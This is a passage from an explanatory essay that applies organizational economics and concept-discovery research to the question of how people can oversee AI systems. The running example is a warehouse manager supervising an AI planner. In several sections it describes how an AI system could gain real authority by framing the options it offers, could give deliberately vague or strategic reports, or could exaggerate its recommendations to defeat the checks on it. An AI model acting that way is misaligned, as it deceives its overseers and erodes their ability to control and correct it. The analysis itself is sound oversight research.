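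Lost information also reduces the number of problems solved. Suppose the human and the AI could solve 10 of the 20 problems that neither can solve alone if they combined what they know. If they managed this every time, she would succeed with 20 of the 30 referrals instead of 10. If they managed it half the time, she would succeed with 15. Ide and Talamàs treat the rate at which the two manage to combine their knowledge as given, but it presumably depends on whether the AI can pass on a partial solution in a form she can use. They quote the mathematician Terence Tao's observation that current AI tools tend either to succeed or to fail, and are bad at creating partial progress.

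A more capable AI can even make her time more valuable. Suppose she and the AI cannot combine their knowledge, and the AI learns to solve 2 of the 10 problems that only she could solve and 8 of the 20 that neither could. It now refers 20 problems to her instead of 30, and she solves 8 of them instead of 10. Her success rate rises from 33 to 40 percent because the AI has taken over a larger share of the problems she could not solve than of those she could. If she and the AI could combine their knowledge perfectly, the AI's progress in its weaker dimension would always make her time less valuable, because she would already have been solving every problem it took over.

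### Approving plans instead of solving problems

These theories are about people who answer questions, but many overseers instead approve plans that an AI system submits as finished. The span formula still applies to them because it only adds up time, but *q* may be higher. In Garicano's model, workers know when they have failed, so they pass up the right problems. An AI system may produce a bad plan without any sign that it has failed. If the overseer therefore has to check every plan, *q* is 1, and the spans of 50 and 10 fall to 10 and 2.

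If the warehouse manager has time to examine only 20 out of 100 plans, she will miss bad ones unless the system includes them all in the 20 it sends her. Her position gets worse as the system gets faster. Ide and Talamàs cite an estimate that AI models work 10 to 100 times faster than people. An overseer with a span of 50 could keep up with 50 workers who each do one task per unit of time, but with only five agents that are ten times as fast.

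It can still be useful for the overseer to approve plans she could not have made. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), whose model Garicano and Prat also review, treat a hierarchy as a series of checks in which a project goes ahead only if everyone accepts it. Suppose an AI system screens its own plans, keeping 95 percent of the good ones and 10 percent of the bad ones. The overseer is a worse judge and approves 90 percent of good plans and 50 percent of bad ones. If her mistakes are independent of the system's, 85.5 percent of good plans and 5 percent of bad plans survive both checks. Her check halves the number of bad plans that go ahead, but it also blocks one in ten of the good plans the system passed. Approving everything would have no effect, and rejecting plans at random would block good and bad ones at the same rate.

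Garicano's rule that knowledge is more worth learning the more often it will be used also applies here. Spending a week studying the customer grouping probably isn't worthwhile for a single winter plan, but it could be if the same grouping affects 50 later plans. This is a reason to have one person review many plans from the same model, as long as the model's concepts don't change with every update.

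### Is there a limit to how far one overseer can stretch?

If AI kept making supervision cheaper, one person might eventually supervise any number of workers. Farach examines what happens if some part of the cost never goes away. The cost per worker is

*c*(*K*) = *f* + (*c*₀ − *f*)/(1 + *γK*),

where *K* is the amount of AI the firm uses for coordination, *c*₀ is the cost without it, *γ* measures how effective it is and *f* is the part that remains. The span is 1/*c*, so it rises towards 1/*f* and never exceeds it. With *c*₀ = 0.3 and *f* = 0.06, two of the values that Farach uses for illustration, a manager can supervise about three people without AI and at most 16 with it. A firm with 1,000 workers would go from six layers to three. If *f* were zero, the span would have no limit.

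The remaining cost stands for consequential decisions whose alternatives nobody can easily try out first, such as whether a newspaper should run a contested story. Farach assumes this cost and doesn't measure it. In firm-level evidence from a sample of more than 3,100 US public firms, Ewens and Giroud (2025) found that firms had fewer layers of management after adopting AI. This is compatible with either a limit to flattening that firms have not yet reached or no limit. Farach also cites a benchmark by Pan and colleagues (2026), in which AI models chose correctly at 62.3 percent of decision points where the deciding evidence was already available, but at only 21 percent of those that needed substantial further work. The benchmark results don't show how well people would have done. If people would have done no better, reserving these decisions for them would take up their time without improving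 the decisions.

Farach's managers and workers are all human, and the paper offers the supervision of AI agents only as an analogy that would need its own test. One reason for caution is that, in Garicano's theory, each worker takes up *h* × *q* of a manager's time, where *h* is the time per question and *q* is the share of problems passed up. A lower limit on *h* therefore doesn't limit the span by itself. If *h* stayed at 0.1 units but *q* fell from 20 percent to 1 percent, the span would rise from 50 to 1,000. With AI agents, the span stays limited only if each agent keeps passing decisions to a person. A company can require this by rule, for example by having a person decide whenever a plan would empty a warehouse, but it then has to employ enough overseers to make those decisions.

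## When is it better to hand over a decision than to have it explained?

A company can give the warehouse manager formal authority over any plan that would empty a warehouse, but this doesn't help her if she cannot assess the plan. She can ask for an explanation and then choose for herself, or she can let the system's choice stand. Economists have studied this choice for superiors who depend on better-informed subordinates, and they find that handing over the decision is often better. Unlike the theories of codes and hierarchies, their models assume that the two sides want somewhat different things.

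### Why an uninformed superior says yes

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models a superior and a subordinate who can carry out one of several projects, or none. The projects look alike until somebody studies them, and some are so bad that neither would pick one blindly. Each studies the projects and learns either what all of them are worth or nothing. If the superior learns what they are worth, she picks her favorite, whatever the subordinate proposed. If only the subordinate learns, he proposes his favorite and she approves it, because on average it is worth something to her and a blind choice could be much worse.

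Let *E* be the chance that the superior learns and *e* the chance that the subordinate does. The subordinate has real authority with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. If the superior is a manager who understands one plan in ten, and the subordinate is a system that has a proposal 95 percent of the time, the system decides 85.5 percent of the time, although the manager could overrule it every time.

How hard she should study depends on how closely the two sides' interests match. Let *B* be the value to her of her favorite project and *αB* the average value to her of the subordinate's favorite. Learning gets her *B*, and not learning gets her *αeB* on average, so she should study until

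(1 − *αe*)*B* = *g*′(*E*),

where *g*′(*E*) is the cost of a little more effort. With *e* = 0.95 and *α* = 0.8, learning is worth 0.24*B*. If better training raises *α* to 0.99, it is worth only about 0.06*B*. So a manager who stops reading the plans of a well-aligned system may be responding sensibly to her situation.

Overload moves real authority downwards in the same way. If a manager's cost of studying plans rises with the square of her total effort, then with ten systems instead of one she should put a tenth as much effort into each, and her chance of understanding any given plan also falls to a tenth. Aghion and Tirole nevertheless conclude that some overload is good for a firm, because a subordinate works harder when his superior is too busy to overrule him often. An AI system presumably doesn't put less work into a plan when rejection is likely, so overloading its manager would probably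 reduce the company's control without making the system work harder.

Urgency matters too. Suppose a plan earns nothing until the manager signs it and becomes obsolete after a fixed period. Studying it delays the returns but may lead her to a better plan. If she is equally likely to work the plan out at any moment, and interest is negligible, Aghion and Tirole's solution is that she should study the plan only while its remaining life is longer than *α*/(1 − *α*) times the average time she needs to understand it. With *α* = 0.8 and an average of two weeks, the limit is eight weeks. She should study a plan that will last 12 weeks for up to four weeks, and sign one that will last six weeks immediately. A tool that halved the time she needs would lower the limit to four weeks. Raising *α* to 0.9 instead would raise it to 18 weeks.

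The system can have real authority even when the manager makes a genuine choice. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority to AI that supports decisions. It argues that a system can gain real authority by proposing the options and framing the trade-offs, while managers keep the formal sign-off. If the system shows the manager three plans that all close the same warehouse, she has no say in whether it closes.

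A superior who doesn't understand a subordinate's plan can still make some use of her formal authority. Aghion and Tirole point out that if one project would harm her, and the subordinate can prove which projects are safe, she can refuse to approve anything until he does. His proof must be what they call hard information, which she can check at no cost. Soft information cannot be checked and amounts to a suggestion. An explanation in terms she doesn't understand is soft information for her, however accurate it is.

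### Why a biased adviser stays vague

An adviser may also report on the circumstances and leave the superior to draw her own conclusions. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that an adviser whose aims differ from hers will be vague on purpose. He divides the possible circumstances into ranges and reports only which range applies. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the proof but confirmed the result.)

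Suppose the manager has to decide how much extra winter stock to buy. The best amount is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1 million, and only the system knows it. Her loss is the square of the error, measured in millions of dollars, so an error of $100,000 gives a loss of 0.1² = 0.01. The system's training put slightly too much weight on avoiding empty shelves, so the system aims *b* = 0.1, or $100,000, above the best amount.

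If she believed exact figures, the system would get the order it aims for by adding $100,000 to each. She would learn to subtract $100,000, the system would add more, and exact figures would soon be useless to her. A two-word code avoids this problem. The system reports either "below $300,000" or "above $300,000", and she orders the middle of that range, $150,000 or $650,000. When the best amount is exactly $300,000, the system aims for $400,000, which is halfway between her two possible orders, so it gains nothing by misreporting the range.

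Jain and Roy (2026), in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, set out the arithmetic for this case. Each range has to be 4*b* longer than the one below it, so a code with *j* words is possible only if *b* is less than 1/(2*j*(*j* − 1)). Her expected loss is then

1/(12*j*²) + (*j*² − 1)*b*²/3.

With *b* = 0.1, the system can use at most two words, and she loses 0.031. If she lets the system order the stock, it orders $100,000 too much every time, and she loses only *b*² = 0.010. Her own orders would be right on average but would not use most of the system's information.

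Handing over the decision is better whenever the conversation would be informative at all. With two or more words, (*j*² − 1)/3 is at least 1, so the loss from talking is greater than *b*², the loss from handing over. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, developed the general argument for delegating to a better-informed subordinate whose aims are close enough to the superior's. If *b* is above about 0.29 in the illustration, she should ignore the system and order $500,000 every time, for a loss of 0.083.

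| Bias *b* | Words in the best strategic report | Loss if she decides after the report | Loss if the system decides | Equal, honest words needed to beat the system's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 (no information) | 0.0833 | 0.0900 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.0308 | 0.0100 | 3 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.0159 | 0.0025 | 6 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 | 29 |

These figures for talking are the best case, and talking carries a risk that handing over the decision does not. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) notes that the same two parties can get stuck in a conversation that conveys less, or nothing, because reports are worthless if the receiver ignores them, though the receiver has no reason to ignore good ones.

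A neutral mediator hardly helps. Jain and Roy give the loss as *b*(1 − *b*)/3, or 0.030 when *b* is 0.1, when the system reports to an ideal mediator who then recommends an order to the manager. A translator who knows both codes perfectly would therefore be little use against a bias, because the system would still choose what to tell the translator.

Dessein finds that it can be better to give the decision to an intermediary. In the illustration, this helps when the bias *b* is large. With *b* = 0.28, the manager loses 0.083 if she decides and 0.078 if the system decides, but only 0.060 if she gives the final say to someone who aims 0.14 too high, because the system will tell that person more than it would tell her. With *b* = 0.1, she does better by handing the decision straight to the system.

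Dessein also finds that keeping a veto usually makes the superior worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme. One reason is presumably that a subordinate who expects a veto proposes what will pass rather than what the circumstances call for. This finding is awkward for human oversight, which often consists of a right to reject.

However, the case for handing over is weaker when there are few options. Suppose the manager can order only $250,000 or $750,000. The system recommends the larger order whenever the best amount is above $400,000, though she would want it only above $500,000. When the system recommends the larger order, the best amount averages $700,000, so she should follow the recommendation. She should also follow a recommendation of the smaller order, so the outcome is the same as if the system had decided. A plan that she can only approve or reject is closer to this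 case than to the choice of an exact amount. Keeping the final say then takes some of her time but doesn't change the outcome.

All this assumes that the system chooses its words for their effect on her decision. A system with a biased aim might still report honestly. According to *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but this is likely to change as agents act for different people and organizations. A system might also learn to report strategically if its training rewarded it for what people did after reading its reports.

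### What inspection would change

If the manager could read the system's calculations directly, she wouldn't have to rely on what it reports. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk, as in Crawford and Sobel's theory, with theories in which an informed party can withhold information but cannot lie. Effective inspection would go further by preventing the system from withholding information too. Whether interpretability tools can provide such inspection is an empirical question. If they can, what she learns depends on her vocabulary and time rather than on the system's aims.

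Suppose she learns by inspection which of *K* equally wide ranges contains the best amount. Her loss is then 1/(12*K*²). With three words, "low", "medium" and "high", it is 0.0093, slightly less than the 0.010 she loses by letting the system decide when *b* is 0.1. A rough but honest vocabulary is therefore enough to justify keeping the decision in that case, but she needs 29 words when *b* is 0.01.

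The words also have to suit the problem. If the overseer's three words cover the lowest tenth, the next tenth and everything else, her loss is 0.043, which is higher than with the system's two strategic words. An overseer whose vocabulary comes from her own past work could easily have words that suit the problem this poorly.

In the illustration, even a perfect explanation, one that let her order exactly the right amount, would save only *b*² per decision compared with letting the system decide. If the bias falls to a tenth, the most an explanation can be worth falls to a hundredth. The three-word report saves only about 0.0007, so she should hand over the decision if the time spent reading it is worth more than that. Better alignment therefore makes human authority harder to justify on grounds of efficiency, even if interpretability tools also improve, unless they reduce the time and effort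 that explanations take at least as fast as *b*² falls.

In *Modes of Communication* (2005), Mathias Dewatripont and Tirole model understanding as depending on both the sender's effort to explain and the receiver's effort to take the explanation in. Suppose the chance of success is the product of the two efforts. If the system explains at 90 percent of its best and the manager gives 10 percent of her full attention, she understands 9 percent of the time. Perfect explanations would raise this to only 10 percent, while doubling her attention would raise it to 18 percent.

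Dewatripont and Tirole also distinguish information about the issue from cues about the speaker's credibility. Someone who cannot judge a plan can still ask whether the adviser has been right before or stands to gain from the advice. The manager relies on such a cue when she signs because earlier plans mostly worked. This takes little effort and is often reasonable, but a record from ordinary winters is weak evidence of what the system would do in an extraordinary one. She may also have no cue that would reveal a bias that makes every plan slightly worse, since she never sees how the better plan would have turned out.

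### When nobody knows the bias

The manager in the illustration knows that *b* is 0.1. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) object that the models by Aghion and Tirole and by Dessein assume a known bias, which is unrealistic for AI systems.

Uncertainty about the bias *b* makes a large difference, because the expected loss from delegating depends on the average of *b*², not on the square of the average bias. Suppose there is a 95 percent chance that *b* is 0.01 and a 5 percent chance that it is 0.5. If the system decides, the expected loss is 0.0126, nearly all of it from the unlikely case. The three-word honest report is now better, with a loss of 0.0093. If *b* were known to be 0.01, an honest report would need 29 words to do better than delegating. Doubts about alignment can therefore justify keeping a decision that would otherwise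 be better to hand over.

Learning the system's bias would help the manager even more. She would let the good kind of system decide and ignore the bad kind, and her expected loss would fall to 0.0043. As long as the system stayed the same, she would need to learn this only once, not for every order. In this example at least, an interpretability tool that revealed what the system aims at would be more useful than one that roughly explained each decision.

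The bias may also change with circumstances. In Jain and Roy's model, a regional manager who likes running a large division wants only slightly more capacity than headquarters when demand is weak, but much more when it is strong. If headquarters can only talk to the manager, it gains most from learning that the conflict has gone, because the manager will then share everything they know. Learning that the conflict is large is most useful when headquarters sets rules for what the manager may do, because it shows when to take discretion away. So a company that lets AI systems decide should focus on identifying the conditions in which their aims diverge most from its own.

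An overseer who doesn't know how often different conditions will occur can still choose the rule with the smallest worst-case loss. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) finds that if the rule is fixed in advance, this loss is *b*² or 1/4, whichever is lower. She should give the system complete freedom if *b* is at most 0.5, and none if it is higher. She can do better by partly randomizing the limits. With *b* = 0.5, the best rule always allows an order of about $410,000 and never allows anything between that and about $590,000. Above this gap, it allows a range of orders with randomly chosen ends, and sometimes no orders at all. When the best amount is zero, the system aims at $500,000, the middle of the gap, so it gains nothing by choosing an order above the gap instead of the one at about $410,000. When the best amount is higher, it chooses an order above the gap if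 the allowed range starts low enough. Randomizing reduces the worst-case loss from 0.25 to about 0.17. With *b* = 0.1, the improvement is negligible.

According to He and colleagues, the same rule remains best in this sense if she knows only the largest value the bias could have. This is a much weaker requirement than knowing the bias itself, but it may still be too strong for a new AI system, because nobody may be able to put a reliable upper limit on how far its aims depart from its overseer's. The result also assumes that the subordinate always errs in the same direction.

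Herrmann and colleagues reach a less favorable result for broad delegation. Someone who is willing to let a system make any decision must expect that she would agree with its preferences if she learned exactly what it believed and wanted. She can be willing to delegate a particular kind of decision under much weaker conditions, because the system's better information may outweigh its different aims. They add that a more capable system can make the same decisions better and also get into situations that a person would not, such as high-stakes automated negotiations. A record of good stock orders is therefore weak support for letting the same system negotiate with suppliers.

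The manager could also give the system partial influence. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (Dixon, 2026) proposes averaging the AI's recommendation with one from an independently validated process, and adjusting the weights as evidence about the AI accumulates. If the alternative to the system's order is always $500,000 and *b* is 0.1, the best weight on the system is about 0.89 and the loss is 0.0089, a little lower than with the three-word report. A strategic system would undermine this by exaggerating its recommendations to offset the averaging. Dixon tested the method on synthetic data and replayed market history, where positions can be averaged, but the manager cannot average two plans that empty different warehouses.

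### Irreversible losses and accountability

Squared error is a convenient measure, but it represents disasters poorly. Suppose one decision in 10,000 causes a loss of 500 in the units of the illustration. This adds 0.05 to the average loss per decision, five times the loss from a bias of 0.1. Aghion and Tirole give the chance of very bad decisions as a reason a superior might rule out full delegation.

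One alternative they consider is to let the subordinate start without approval and give the superior the right to stop him later. She then intervenes only when the gain is larger than the cost of reversing what he has done. This suits decisions such as stock orders, which the company can partly correct the following week. It works less well for emptying a warehouse, and it gives no protection against an irreversible loss. When a decision risks such a loss, the superior has to exercise her authority before the subordinate acts.

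Prior approval helps only if the person giving it can recognize a dangerous plan. If she cannot, it would probably be more useful to require evidence she can check that a plan does no irreversible harm. She could then spend her limited time on that narrower question, without having to understand why the plan is better than every alternative.

Accountability is another reason, besides efficiency, to give a person authority. Arrow wanted decision makers to be answerable to those who carry out their decisions, and an AI system cannot be answerable in the way that a manager can. In the illustration with *b* = 0.01, a manager who decides from a three-word honest report loses about 0.0092 more per order than if she had let the system decide. A company, or the public, might reasonably accept that loss to have a person who made the decision and can defend it. This argument is much weaker if the manager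 signs whatever the system proposes, because she can then answer for the decision only by taking the blame.

Aghion and Tirole describe a legal view that liability should take real authority into account. On this view, courts should hold directors and parent companies more liable for harm to others when they are involved in fewer activities or with fewer subordinates, because they can then better control what happens. If courts treated overseers of AI systems the same way, a company could reduce its managers' liability by giving each of them more systems to oversee, which would also leave them less able to decide anything.

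## Do AI systems have concepts that people lack?

Translation costs matter for oversight only if AI systems use concepts that need translating. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) start from the premise that people and machines share some concepts but that each also has concepts the other lacks. They don't claim to have shown this. They also expect that seemingly shared concepts, such as sentiment or high-quality code, would turn out to differ if researchers examined them closely.

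Their best-known example is a move in the board game Go. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's top players, and its 37th move in the second game, which it won, surprised everyone who knew how strong players usually play. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that a general concept may have motivated the move, but nobody has yet identified one. So the move shows that AlphaGo played better than people expected, but not that it had a concept they lacked.

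They also argue that the gap will grow as systems become superhuman, since people by definition don't yet know how to do superhuman things. However, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) lists three possible sources of superhuman ability: raw computing power, new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, and knowledge that people don't have. Only the third clearly supports the premise. Schut and colleagues study the second and third together, and their work is the best evidence so far.

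### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. It combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Schut and colleagues wanted to find out why it prefers one line of play to another, without deciding in advance what to look for. They searched one of the network's layers for a direction, meaning a set of weights on the layer's units, that scores positions in the chosen line higher than those in a rejected line. Of the directions that do this, they picked one that uses as few units as possible.

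Suppose a layer has three units. Their values are (2, 1, 3) and then (3, 1, 1) along the chosen line, and (1, 1, 3) and then (1, 2, 1) along the rejected line. The weights (1, 0, 0) give the chosen line scores of 2 and 3 and the rejected line scores of 1 and 1, so the first unit alone is enough to distinguish the two lines. One of the layers used in the study has 16,384 units.

Most directions found this way are useless or already familiar to chess players, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters. The first kept only concepts that another AI could learn. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. A concept passed if training on its positions helped more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.

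The second filter was novelty. Schut and colleagues fed AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games through the network and extracted the main patterns from each. They kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games reproduced it more accurately than the same number of patterns from the grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts, so about 17 out of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters. The novelty test only compares games, and a player may know an idea that rarely appears in games, so the reactions of strong players are important evidence too.

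The four grandmasters in the study were all current or former world champions. Each first tried to solve about four puzzles per concept, for three or four concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, with no names or explanations for the concepts, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
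|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Everyone improved, but the numbers are small. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If the training had no effect, at least eight of the ten concepts that changed would still improve about one time in 18. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because eight gains and two losses that add up to a net 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.3 across the 13 concepts.

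Seeing the solutions may also have primed the grandmasters to look for counterintuitive moves in general. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think players at this level already look for such moves. A comparison group that studied other difficult positions would have helped to settle the question.

Two positions illustrate one of the concepts the grandmasters studied. In one, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the opponent's king, then retreated it to the same square. The weakness later made a queen sacrifice worthwhile. In the other position, AlphaZero prepared to give up a pawn close to its own king. Schut and colleagues admit that what the two plans have in common may not be obvious. The grandmaster who studied this concept still went from solving none of its four puzzles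 to solving two.

The warehouse manager's problem with the brewery and the hospitals is similar, so she might learn the grouping from examples even if nobody could put it into words. But her chances are probably worse than those of the grandmasters, who are among the best players in the world and studied only concepts that an earlier version of AlphaZero had been able to learn. Because the study excluded concepts that were too hard for that version, it can't show what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn.

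It is also unclear how new the concepts are. The grandmasters called some ideas "something new" and "not natural", but the ingredients, such as provoking a weakness or sacrificing a piece, were familiar. Schut and colleagues suspect that AlphaZero differs from people mainly in which ideas it applies in which positions. A direction that separates chosen lines from rejected ones might also only be correlated with the reason for the choice. AlphaZero probably uses some combinations of ideas that even world champions don't, so the study gives the premise modest support.

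AlphaZero's concepts also overlap heavily with human ones. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could accurately predict many human chess concepts from the network's internal activity, although its training did not reward playing like a human.

### Do capable models end up with the same concepts?

If AlphaZero arrived at human chess concepts by itself, perhaps any good learner would. In 2024 Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed that increasingly capable models converge on a shared statistical picture of the world, even if they have different designs or are trained on different kinds of data, such as images and text. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis.

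Researchers can test the hypothesis by comparing which items two models represent as similar. Suppose one model processes 1,000 pictures and another processes their captions. For each item, researchers list its neighbors in each model, meaning the ten other items that the model represents most similarly to it. Two unrelated models would share about 1 percent of these neighbors by chance, so an overlap of 20 percent would mean that they organize the items in partly the same way.

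Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger models can get higher similarity scores just because they are larger. For example, if researchers compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and keep the best match, there are 100 chances of a lucky match between two 10-layer models and 1,600 between two 40-layer models. They corrected for this by shuffling the data to see what scores arise by chance. After the correction, the apparent convergence in the models' overall arrangement of items largely disappeared. Models still placed the same items near each other, but not at similar distances.

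The correction is disputed. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that applying it to the best match across layers can make a trend disappear, so they consider overall convergence an open question. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence that models converge "overwhelming" but reports no consensus on what they converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that some of the apparent agreement may come from spurious correlations. The agreement on neighbors seems the safest of these findings because it survived a correction designed to remove chance matches.

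Even strong convergence among models would not show that they converge on human concepts. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) points out that Huh and colleagues mentioned the connection to human brains only in passing. The manager's staff would probably list other breweries as the brewery's nearest neighbors, while her system lists hospitals. If other companies' systems also listed hospitals, their lists would match, but the systems would still be hard for her to understand. A translation that worked for one system would then probably work for the others, so companies could share the cost of producing it.

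### When translation is guaranteed

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when two agents can be sure that one's concepts are translatable into the other's. Each agent in their theory explains what it observes with a latent variable, a hidden quantity that it infers but doesn't see. The agents may use completely different latent variables. The first agent's variable is nevertheless certain to be translatable under three conditions:

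1. Both agents make the same predictions about two parts of the world.
2. Each agent's variable explains everything that connects the two parts. For someone who knows the variable, observing one part is no further help in predicting the other.
3. Either part alone is enough to work out the first agent's variable.

The second agent can then always work out the first agent's variable from its own. By condition 3, each part contains the information in the first agent's variable. By condition 2, the second agent's variable captures all the information the two parts share, so it must include the first agent's variable.

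Temperature is one of their examples. If two small regions of gas are some distance apart in a closed container, measuring either one gives the temperature almost exactly. Once an observer knows the temperature, she learns nothing more about one region from the details of the other. So an agent that predicts both regions equally well, and can explain the connection between them, must have a concept equivalent to temperature, whatever name it uses.

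Without condition 3, translation isn't guaranteed. The second agent could use one of the two parts as its variable. This satisfies condition 2, because someone who already knows that part learns nothing more from observing the variable. But translation fails if that part isn't enough to work out the first agent's variable.

Whether condition 3 holds can depend on how much data each part contains. Suppose a coin lands heads either 60 or 40 percent of the time, and both are equally likely. Guessing the coin's bias from a single flip gives the right answer only 60 percent of the time, but guessing from the majority result of 500 flips is almost always right. So with two batches of 500 flips, the bias comes very close to meeting the condition. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if the conditions hold approximately, the guarantee of translation also holds approximately.

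Suppose a hidden condition affects both the brewery's orders and the hospitals'. If a season of orders from either is enough to identify the condition, and the condition explains everything the two sets of orders have in common, the system's variable is a good candidate for translation. But the guarantee also requires the manager to predict these orders as well as the system does and to have her own explanation of the connection, and she meets neither requirement.

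This is a serious limitation for overseeing more capable systems, because their advantage is often better prediction. The agents can still disagree about other things, so the guarantee can cover the parts of the business where the manager and the system predict equally well. The guarantee is weakest where the system knows something the manager doesn't, which is where she most needs a translation.

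Wentworth and Lorell also point out that variables meeting these conditions don't always exist, and that agents still have to find out which words refer to which variables. The theorem guarantees that a translation is possible in principle, but finding it might take far longer than the hour she has.

### The same categories with different details

The evidence from language models points to a different kind of gap. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared more than 40 models with people's judgments from classic psychology experiments of the 1970s. People had judged how well 1,049 items fitted 34 everyday categories, such as whether a chair is a good example of furniture. For each model, an algorithm sorted the items into as many groups as people had used, based on the lists of numbers with which the model represents them.

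The groups matched human categories fairly well. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is a perfect match, models averaged about 0.55 at their best layer. A model's design mattered more than its size. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, equaling or beating some models a hundred times larger.

The models matched people much less well on finer distinctions. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, so Shani and colleagues checked whether each model represented "robin" as more similar to "bird". The correlation with people's ratings was below 0.2 for most models, though BERT reached 0.38. A correlation of 1 would mean the same ranking, and 0 would mean no relationship. The layers that separated categories best were generally worse at ranking the items within them.

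This doesn't prove that the models lack the information. A model might store the fact that robins are typical birds somewhere other than in the similarity between two words, and might rank the birds correctly if asked. The study needed access to the models' internal numbers, so it couldn't include closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude. Newer or larger systems may do better, though among the models tested, size alone was a poor guide.

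Shani and colleagues explain the difference as a trade-off between compression and meaning. Broad groups are simple but put unlike things together, much as a vague word in Crémer and colleagues' theory leaves the receiver with more diagnosis to do. The study scores a set of groups as

*L* = complexity + β × spread,

where complexity is the number of bits of information that an item's group provides about which item it is, spread is the average squared distance between items and the center of their group, and β sets the weight on spread. A lower score is better. Suppose β is 1 and there are eight items. Two groups of four have a complexity of 1 bit, and four groups of two have a complexity of 2. If the spread is 1.5 with two groups and 0.8 with four, the scores are 2.5 and 2.8, so two groups are better.

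By this measure, the models' groups were better than human categories at every number of groups tested. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" categories because these are useful for flexible reasoning. The comparison is somewhat unfair to people because it measures spread using the models' own numbers, and the sorting algorithm chooses groups that keep this spread low. Human categories would probably look inefficient by this standard even if people and models understood the items equally well. The weak match on typical examples is better evidence that people and models differ.

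The study shows that the same category can have a different internal structure in a language model than in people, which could mislead an overseer without her noticing. If a system reports that a plan is safe for "typical retail customers", the manager might count the same people as retail customers but think of quite different ones as typical. The study doesn't show that language models have concepts people lack, because every category in it came from people.

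### Does training on human text close the gap?

Unlike AlphaZero, which was not trained on text, a language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing. Someone could reasonably object that such a model already has our concepts and can explain anything else in our words. Hewitt and colleagues accept that any machine concept may be describable in ordinary language, but they expect the description to be long and cumbersome.

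If so, the length of a description may not be much of an obstacle. Suppose the customer grouping takes 60 words to describe and comes up in 100 plans. Reading the description every time adds 6,000 words, or about half an hour at 200 words a minute. The manager could easily spare that time if the description were accurate and she understood it.

The more serious problem is that a system can use words correctly without basing its decisions on the concepts they name. Training on text rewards a model for predicting what people would write. If a developer then trains it to produce profitable plans, the plans may depend on unnamed patterns while the model still describes the plans in the usual words. Suppose the system's explanation for grouping the brewery with the hospitals is "seasonal demand". The manager could replace the brewery in the data with another business that has the same seasonal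 pattern. If the system doesn't group that business with the hospitals, seasonal demand can't be the whole reason.

Finding a human concept inside a model doesn't show whether the model also has concepts that people lack. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a model that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. They tried to detect six human concepts, such as control of the center, from the activity in its layers. Their best method was right about 80 to 85 percent of the time for well-defined concepts in the early layers. By layer 15 of 18, accuracy was typically between 50 and 65 percent, which is not much better than guessing if half the positions contained the concept.

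Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the model becomes less human-like as it gets closer to choosing a move. They may be right, but the model might instead use the human concepts early on and then discard them, so that the late layers mainly represent the move itself. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would have to alter a concept inside the model and see whether its move changes.

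People's explanations of their own decisions are also hard to check, and we usually accept them, but we have more reason to think that other people mean what we mean. Wentworth and Lorell note that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must already have narrowed down the possible meanings. A language model sees far more examples and could learn to use a word correctly from a very different starting point. The manager can rely on much of this shared background when a colleague tells her that demand is seasonal, but the system's correct use of "seasonal" is weaker evidence that it means what she does.

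## How can the cost of translating a model's concepts be measured?

The warehouse manager might have the system's customer grouping translated if she knew what that would require of her. Researchers have many measures that could help, but they cover four separate quantities: how similar the system's representation is to her own, how much information a translation loses, how long the translation is, and how much time she needs to learn and use it. Each is a poor guide to the others. The system could represent most customers much as she does but use a single grouping that takes a page to describe. A one-word label for that grouping would lose nearly all the information. A precise page might take her two minutes or a week to learn and use, depending on what she already knows.

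### How similar are two representations?

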